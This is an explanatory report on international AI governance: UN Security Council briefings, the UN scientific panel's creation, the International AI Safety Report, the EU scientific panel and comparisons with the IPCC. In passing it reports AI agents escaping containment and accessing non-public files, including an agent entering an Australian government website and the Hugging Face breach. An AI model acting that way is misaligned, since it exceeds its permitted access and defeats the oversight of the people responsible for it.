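Kratsios again spoke for the United States. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported him saying that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". He thought elected national representatives should write the rules for their own countries, and the Council should help states share good practice and build their own expertise. He called AI "superintelligence" throughout, because President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that "artificial" made it sound fake.

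Kratsios was responding to a larger proposal than most of the briefers had made. Amodei had requested narrow agreements, tests and incident reports, and a national government could issue the licences that Bengio wanted. Kratsios also told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, which is an argument for testing it. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that his government was already working with leading laboratories to evaluate new models. His main disagreement with Amodei about testing was whether the standards should be national or global.

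Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. He also accused unnamed "major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" by monopolising technology and forming exclusive groups. He argued that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards and endanger everyone's security. He said China favoured open-source AI and did not want the technology to become a game for rich countries and rich people. Delangue had a similar case for open models, but made it on behalf of companies defending themselves rather than countries that fear exclusion.

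Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and to the rebellious computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wanted an international framework to secure AI's benefits and prevent its worst consequences. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said technology leaders were telling governments plainly that preventing catastrophe could not be left to the leaders themselves, and he agreed. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

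France and Britain treated the executives' warnings as a reason for international rules. The United States heard the same warnings but rejected such rules. China supported rules, partly as a check on American companies and export policy.

### The briefers and their requests

| Meeting | Briefer | Employer | Main risk | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jack Clark | Anthropic | Unpredictable systems whose safety companies cannot guarantee | Tests for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws |
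| July 2023 | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Human extinction through superintelligence | A Council working group on AI |
| December 2024 | Yann LeCun | Meta; New York University | A few companies controlling access to information | Shared open-source models and rules that do not hinder them |
| December 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | Concentration of AI in a few companies and countries | Public investment and a multilateral research institute |
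| September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; LawZero, a research organisation | Misuse and loss of control | Coordinated international safeguards |
| September 2025 | Yejin Choi | Stanford University | Concentration of AI progress | Investment in smaller, more adaptable models |
| September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; LawZero | AI agents that escape control | Licensing of frontier models |
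| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Misuse and loss of control | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, common tests and incident reporting |
| September 2026 | Sam Altman | OpenAI | Systems that outpace institutions; concentrated power | Standards shaped by accountable governments |
| September 2026 | Clément Delangue | Hugging Face | Unequal access to powerful AI | Disclosure of incidents; open-source models |

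### What changed over the four meetings

Companies provided one of the two outside briefers in 2023, one of two in 2024, neither of the two in 2025 and three of four in 2026. The move towards chief executives was sudden. No head of an AI company had briefed the first three meetings, and LeCun, who worked for Meta, was a research scientist. By 2026 there was a practical reason to invite company heads, because the incidents that worried governments had happened in the companies' own tests and on their own servers, and their staff knew about them first-hand. The companies also had a commercial interest in how the Council understood those incidents.

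The evidence also became more concrete. Zeng had described a possible future in 2023, while Bengio and Delangue could describe an actual break-in. On the day they spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files.

Some of the testimony hardly changed over time. Anthropic asked for better tests in both 2023 and 2026. At every meeting, briefers also complained about the power of a few companies or countries. These briefers included LeCun, who saw no existential risk, and Altman, who runs one of the companies concerned. Concentrated power has been a more constant theme of the testimony than loss of control. It is also harder for the Council to act on, because the United States and China have vetoes.

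The Council returned to the subject again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Fu said in the same debate that states should not stretch the idea of national security too far or erect technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He had made much the same complaint in September.

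### The limits of a briefing

Nobody reviews a briefing before the Council hears it, and speakers do not have to give sources. LeCun worked for the company that makes Llama when he gave figures for it. Amodei relied on Anthropic's own account when he said how much code its model writes. Bengio cited confirmation by independent experts, which a written assessment would have to support with references. All three may have been right, but ambassadors could not tell from the speeches alone.

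No one cross-examines the briefers. In formal meetings, members mostly deliver prepared statements, so a surprising claim may get no response. A questioner could have asked Amodei which test result would make Anthropic slow down and who would decide, or asked Delangue whether the open models he recommends would help attackers as much as defenders.

On 2 September 2026, the Council discussed using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts in an informal interactive dialogue, a format that leaves more room for questions than a formal meeting. A week later, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* put the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. The General Assembly has a scientific panel, but the Council has no regular way to draw on such work. The report recommends recurring briefings and better use of the Council's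 existing expert bodies, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new one.

One advantage of a formal briefing over a private conversation is that the UN publishes a word-for-word record, so Amodei's promise to slow down as much as necessary is now an official public statement by the head of Anthropic. Governments can quote it back to him, although the Council has no procedure for checking whether the company has kept the promise.

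## How does the UN's scientific panel on AI work?

The UN panel grew out of a temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres set up in October 2023 to study how governments could cooperate on AI. In September 2024 the group published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel within the UN and a new policy dialogue. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the UN counted 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international efforts to govern AI.

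Governments accepted both recommendations that same month in the Global Digital Compact. They promised to create the panel but put off deciding who would sit on it and how it would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on those questions, which ended with resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

### How much control governments wanted

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the main dispute over the panel. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for governments to influence the panel. There was wide agreement that technology companies should not influence it.

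The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council to win political support for the reports. The council could have changed a report's wording by a two-thirds vote, and would have approved the final text by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds. The resolution did not create this council, and governments have no vote on what the panel writes.

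Unlike the UN's AI panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This takes time and lets governments weaken sentences they dislike, but it also makes the summary harder for them to reject. Governments can more easily dismiss a report by the UN's AI panel because none of them agreed to its wording.

They also failed to agree on detailed working rules. Oweke wrote that they settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides how experts write reports and handle conflicts of interest, but the UN panel has to work out most of its procedures itself.

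### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly did settle the panel's basic structure:

- Membership: 40 people serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, such as an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.
- Selection: The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 names, which the General Assembly appoints. He has to consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate.
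- Leadership: The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They may also elect up to three vice-chairs.
- Output: The panel reviews existing research in thematic briefs and in an annual report, which it presents at the Global Dialogue.

Candidates must also disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

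The Assembly asked the panel to review existing research and did not ask it to run experiments. This limits what the panel can find out about models whose developers have published little.

These rules may change in 2027, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and can decide whether and how the panel continues. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so governments that dislike the panel's work could try to change its mandate while those members are still serving.

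### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the culture and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the UN Secretariat.

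Guterres recommended 40 names, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no vote.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and told the Assembly that the UN should not dictate AI governance. She said her government would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

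Her first complaint fits the resolution poorly, since neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can make rules. A government that opposes international rules might still worry that a shared assessment would make them easier to negotiate. Her complaint about transparency has more substance, because the FAQ lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them against each other, for example when a stronger researcher competed with one from a less represented region.

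The United States had let the resolution itself pass without a vote six months earlier. Its opposition in February did not affect the two Americans on the list, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, because members do not represent their governments.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject him without also rejecting the other 39. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

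Some supporters attached requests to their votes. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Who the members are

The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. This table sorts them by the groups that the UN uses for its elections:

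| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Germany (2), United States (2), Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
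| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Western group contains about 30 of the UN's 193 member states but has more than a third of the seats. The panel is still far less concentrated geographically than the industry it studies, since citizens of the United States and China fill only four of the 40 seats on the official list.

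A member's nationality is only a rough guide to the conditions they know best. Rita Orji, whom the panel lists under Nigeria, holds a research chair at Dalhousie University in Canada, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*. The panel lists Ressa under the Philippines, but she is also a US citizen.

The members work in three broad fields: core technical research; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and social impact. Palmer studies how computers can represent the meaning of words in complex sentences. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. Sonia Livingstone, from Britain, studies children's rights online. Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

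The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, in New York on 3 March 2026. Bengio, who is from Canada, holds the position for a developed country, and Ressa holds the one for a developing country. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Ressa won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism. They guide the panel's discussions and answer governments' questions in the General Assembly, but the resolution does not authorize them to approve a report on behalf of the other members.

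Their influence comes partly from the attention they receive. When the panel released its preliminary report, they published a separate joint message, in which they said the race for competitive advantage was "leading the world into risks". The other 38 members did not write the message, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake it for part of the report.

### Three months to write a report

The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for 2026 before Guterres had appointed the panel that would report to it. Selecting and appointing the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took more than half of the time between the resolution and the Dialogue. The panel described three months of intensive work after its first meeting, with one three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings. The virtual meetings averaged more than four a week, and the members lived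 in many different time zones and mostly had other jobs.

Three people from the United Nations University, a research institution within the UN system, helped the panel with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, including the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, also helped the panel.

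This secretariat draws on several UN agencies, but the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads, coordinates them. Oweke wrote that governments had wanted to draw on several agencies and had been unwilling to put the office in charge. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

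The panel did not have time for a full outside consultation. It called the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which it planned to hold later. Among the report's 386 numbered references, the same volume of an OECD study of schools appears three times within four entries. The panel also attributed articles of the European Convention on Human Rights to the European Court of Human Rights. These errors are small and do not undermine the findings, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them, and might have caught more serious ones if there were any.

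According to the FAQ, governments were to receive an "inaugural annual report" in July. The panel met that deadline but called its document preliminary, and it announced in a press release that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

In its preliminary report, the panel listed possible subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and whether existing governance measures work. It then devoted its first brief to the Hugging Face breach, which happened after the report came out. The panel can choose such subjects itself, but it also said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This gives governments some influence over its agenda, though the resolution sets out no procedure for assigning them.

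### What "broad consensus" means

The members declared their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel has not said how much support counts as broad, so readers cannot tell whether nearly everyone accepted a given finding or a sizeable minority opposed it. If the panel had required unanimity, any one of its 40 members could have blocked a sentence, whereas a two-thirds vote would have allowed 27 members to approve a sentence that 13 rejected.

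The wording could describe either a small or a large disagreement. If each of the 40 members rejected a different sentence, nobody would endorse the whole report, yet every sentence would have at least 39 supporters. The same wording would also cover a report in which a third of the members rejected the most important conclusion.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this on 8 July, a week after the report's release. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of its task. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority views, much as Britain had in February. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the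 panel.

The criticism of the panel's method is fair, but it slightly overstates the problem with the text. On elections, for example, the panel wrote that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It also noted that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ because economists make different assumptions. But these passages concern experts in general and do not show whether the panel's own members disagreed.

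### Does the report avoid prescribing policy?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly followed the rule against prescribing policy when it discussed open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It described how such models help developers in poorer countries and allow outside scrutiny, and explained that nobody can withdraw a model after release, even if criminals use it to write malicious software. It did not tell governments whether to restrict these models.

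Elsewhere in the chapter on governance, the panel came closer to giving advice. It wrote that a "balanced approach" would combine binding law with voluntary measures. It called platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", judged the existing ones too partial, and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". It cited no research for these statements, although it did for most of the chapter's other points. The United States had rejected a UN role in governing AI only months earlier, so the panel was taking a mild position in an ongoing political dispute.

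Some readers found recommendations in the report. Fudan University summarised it as suggesting continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more independent testing. Most officials would read a statement that current tests are inadequate as advice to pay for better ones, even though it is not strictly a recommendation.

The panel's choice of subjects can also influence policy. Tucker and colleagues questioned why it gave so much prominence to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms of AI systems already in use. They also thought it should have built on existing rules such as the EU's AI Act. They wanted the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, because a panel could follow its mandate in every sentence and still steer governments by deciding what to put first.

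Guterres is not a member of the panel, and its mandate does not restrict him. UN News reported that he told governments at the launch, "do not wait". Diplomats received the panel's evidence and Guterres's call to act on it at the same event.

On the whole, the panel kept to its mandate when it discussed particular laws and was less careful when it discussed international institutions.

### What the non-military limit leaves out

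Governments tightened the panel's restriction to non-military subjects as they negotiated. In a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June applied them to the resolution as well. By 17 July, the text also applied them to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution kept this wording. The panel therefore cannot take up a military subject even if its members consider it urgent.

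As a result, the panel gives governments no findings on whether a weapon can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or on the use of AI in nuclear command.

The panel concluded that the limit also excludes the military side of chemical and biological risks. The panel can study whether a model would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same model would help a state's weapons programme, although much of the science is the same. The limit probably makes it harder to explain why governments compete over AI, since many expect a military advantage from it.

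There were practical reasons to accept the exclusion of military AI. Governments already had a separate forum for autonomous weapons, and they might have insisted on a vote if the resolution had covered their armed forces.

The boundary is less clear in cybersecurity, where spies, soldiers and criminals can use the same tools. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach fell within its mandate because it dealt with a private company's agents. The panel could not have examined the case if an army had been running them. In the brief, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

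## How are other expert bodies on AI built?

The UN panel cannot demand evidence from anyone, and governments have no vote on what it writes. The European Union's scientific panel, by contrast, can ask for a company's documents and trigger an inquiry into a model. Member governments approve the summaries of the IPCC, which is the usual template for proposals on AI. The International AI Safety Report is closer to the UN panel's design, though its chair has much more control over the text.

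### The International AI Safety Report

Britain asked Bengio to lead the assessment that governments had agreed to at the Bletchley summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that more than 30 people wrote the latest edition, led by Bengio, the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and the leads of individual chapters. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so reviewers had no power to remove a sentence they objected to.

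Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, yet it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views. This makes sense for a synthesis, because a chair may have to report findings that he doubts. His responsibility also means that he can settle disputes among the writers, whereas the UN panel has to find broad consensus among 40 equals. The drawback is that readers must trust one person's judgement of contested evidence. Bengio reduced this problem by recruiting people who disagree with him. The writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, and the senior advisers include his colleague Arvind Narayanan. The two have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, is also a senior adviser.

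The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists government nominees including Canada's chief science adviser and an official from France's national AI coordination office. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and China nominated Yi Zeng, who had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. Some nominees could speak for a ministry and others only for themselves, but all gave technical advice and none approved the text.

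The secretariat depends heavily on Britain. Nine of its 14 named staff work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the other five work for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British state also owns the report's copyright. If a future British government lost interest, the report could lose most of its support staff.

After the UK government's interim report and the first full edition, Bengio added shorter papers between editions. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues published a "key update" on what AI systems could do and what this meant for risk (*International AI Safety Report 2025*). Bengio and colleagues published another in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

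Bengio and colleagues narrowed that edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. They also added scenarios and forecasts based on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. The narrower scope was partly meant to complement the new UN panel, which could cover the wider harms. Five months later, however, the Umeå researchers complained that the UN panel also gave frontier models too much prominence. A government that wants evidence on biased hiring software may therefore find less of it across the two assessments than this division of labour suggests.

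### Which governments backed the 2026 edition?

Bengio and colleagues credit nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". Their list has 29 countries, including Britain, China, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and three organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN), so the total exceeds 30 only if the organisations are counted.

The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition but is not on this list. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the US had declined to back the report, and Bengio confirmed it. The omission alone would not be conclusive, because the word "including" introduces the list, which may therefore be incomplete.

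The report still drew on American expertise despite losing the US government's support. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But it lost a link to the one government with direct authority over most of the leading developers.

Even the 29 countries did not endorse the findings. Each nominated someone to comment on a draft, but the disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any government that supported the work. The ministers responsible for AI in Britain and India went a little further by writing forewords.

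### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU created its panel to help enforce the AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. The panel advises the office and can warn it about particular models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission chooses them after an open call. It must appoint at least one national of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if a qualified person applies, and no more than three from any of them. Their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

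The European Commission opened its call for experts for the AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 and closed it in mid-September (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The EU took more than eight months to choose among its applicants, while the UN took less than four.

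An EU panel member cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule would probably exclude some members of the UN panel, such as those whose main job is at a large technology company. EU panel members also publish declarations of interest. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests.

The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, as chair of the EU panel, and Bengio as one of 11 members from outside the EU and its three partner countries. Bengio also sits on the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. At least three other members of the EU panel contributed to the 2026 report as writers or senior advisers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was an informal reviewer. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but when two of these bodies reach the same conclusion, a minister should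 not treat it as two fully separate opinions.

The panel can also ask for unpublished evidence from companies. If a third of the members agree, the expert in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider. The office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the few experts working on the task can see the documents.

### What follows a "qualified alert"

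A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if it exceeds the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the company.

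A simple majority of the members has to support the alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do, starting when it has all the information it asks for. If it takes no action, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to publish its reasons.

If the office acts, it first informs the board of EU member states. It can then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model itself. In serious cases, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. The regulation provides for three panel members to advise on these measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce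 those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by 25 November 2026. There may have been one that it did not publish, since the rules allow it to withhold confidential material.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the panel during the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, so nobody could send the alerts that the law provided for.

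The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic then gave the panel its first major case. It held a special meeting on 9 October, and its members suggested questions for the AI Office to include in its information requests to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The office could make these requests without an alert, so the panel influenced them through ordinary advice.

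Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers the Act sufficient. If it does not cover such models, the panel may be unable to use its unusual powers against the behaviour that worries it most.

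### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which selects authors from nominees put forward by governments and observer organisations. The authors work unpaid and review existing research. The first volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, had 234 authors, who had to answer 78,007 review comments.

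Experts review the authors' first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft, together with an early version of the "summary for policymakers", which ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary. Their delegates then meet the authors and go through it line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them line by line.

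Governments find it harder to disown findings they have approved. In 2021, delegates from 195 governments, including major oil exporters, agreed to a sentence saying roughly that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Negotiators from those countries can hardly reopen the point when their own delegations approved it.

The protection has limits. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

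The procedure is also slow. The sixth assessment took about eight years. In March 2023 the meeting to approve its final synthesis ran two days over schedule, and some delegates from poorer countries had gone home before it ended.

Governments can also cut text they find inconvenient. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the fifth assessment's chapter on international cooperation, protested in a 2014 open letter that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the corresponding section of the summary. He wrote that they did so because many of them were also negotiating a climate treaty and objected to anything that might weaken their position. The evidence was still public in the full chapter, but a minister who read only the summary would have missed most of it.

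### Statements that scientists organise themselves

Scientists have also organized expert bodies without governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", limits that no developer should cross. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Official talks between the United States and China had not produced anything as specific.

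More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They agreed that research should focus on how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and keep control of them after release. A research agenda is easier to agree on than a rule because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

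In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly. Less than five months later, she joined a panel that is not allowed to recommend policy.

After the incidents of 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries issued a newer letter on 13 October. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. LeCun did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect poor engineering.

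His absence shows a weakness of all such letters. Only people who agree sign them, so readers can learn little from even 400 names about how many experts read the text and declined. An assessment with appointed members and outside reviewers includes at least some people who did not choose the conclusion in advance.

### The designs compared

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who controls the text | Government approval | How often it reports | Formal powers |
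|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" | No | Every year, with briefs in between | None over companies or states |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair leads the writing team; governments nominate the advisory panel | The chair and writers | No | About every year, with occasional updates | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The members; a majority for an alert | No | When the AI Office asks or the panel sees a risk | Qualified alerts; requests for company documents |
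| IPCC | Bureau of scientists, from nominations | The authors, with governments for the summary | Yes, line by line for the summary | A full assessment every five to eight years, with special reports in between | None |
| Scientists' joint statements | Nobody; people choose to sign | The organisers and signatories | No | Whenever they like | None |

### Which design suits which purpose?

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" became common in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that the world needed a similar body for AI. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same case in the *Financial Times*. They thought governments could not regulate AI without understanding it, and wanted an independent group of experts to tell governments what AI could do and how it was likely to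 develop.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues doubted that one body could do the whole job. They recommended separating a UN process that would include many countries from an assessment of risks led by independent scientists. Governments now have something close to this, although Bengio's role in both efforts makes them less separate than their formal structure suggests.

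Much of the argument for the IPCC model supports only a neutral summary of the evidence, which governments do not need to approve line by line. Their approval is most useful when they are about to negotiate a treaty and need wording that none of them will dispute, such as a definition of loss of control or of a serious incident. They could approve a few such definitions without approving an entire summary. The Oxford Martin proposal for a two-thirds vote would have been another compromise, since no single government could have blocked a sentence.

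Requiring full approval for a broad assessment of AI would probably do more harm than good at present. The IPCC's strongest sentences survived because decades of measurements supported them. Much of the evidence on AI is new, disputed or held by companies, so a delegate would find it easier to argue that a finding was premature. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. With a veto over the text, either it or China could have weakened any passage about its own developers.

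Warnings about a specific event need a different procedure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face breach as an "advance unedited version" about ten weeks after the attack. It could hardly have done so if 193 governments had needed to approve the wording. The EU's alert could be faster still, and a regulator has to consider it. A UN body could not simply copy the power to issue such alerts, because they work only when backed by an authority that can demand documents and restrict a product.

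The International AI Safety Report suits officials who need technical detail and have staff to read it. A joint statement is better for putting a demand on the agenda, because its signatories can ask for exactly what they want. They could not do that while also writing a neutral assessment, and the same limit applies to Bengio and Ressa when they speak for the UN panel.

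## Which risks do the scientists report, and on what evidence?

The two main assessments report many of the same risks but sort them differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) go by cause:

- Malicious use: people use AI to do harm, through crimes involving fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: the system itself fails, for example by inventing facts or escaping human control.
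- Systemic risks: harm comes from AI's spread through society and the economy, such as lost jobs or weaker independent judgement.

EU law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. A cyberattack that Bengio and colleagues would class as malicious use could therefore be a systemic risk under EU law.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organized its preliminary report by field. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) listed seven fields, including AI science, the economy, human rights, child safety and governance. This let the panel cover subjects outside the narrower scope of Bengio and colleagues' assessment, such as AI's energy and water use and the market power of a few firms. Bengio and colleagues examine fewer risks in more depth. For example, they devote a section to biological and chemical weapons,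 while the UN panel gives the subject a few sentences.

Neither arrangement shows a minister how well researchers have established each risk. Some risks already have identifiable victims. For others, experiments show what AI can do, but there is little evidence from ordinary life. The case for the most severe risks depends largely on inference, or on studies that disagree.

### Harms already on record

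Sexual deepfakes have some of the clearest victims. A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. The UN panel cites an estimate by UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, that people have made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Neither figure gives the total amount of such material, because UNICEF estimated the number of victims and the foundation counted only what its analysts had seen.

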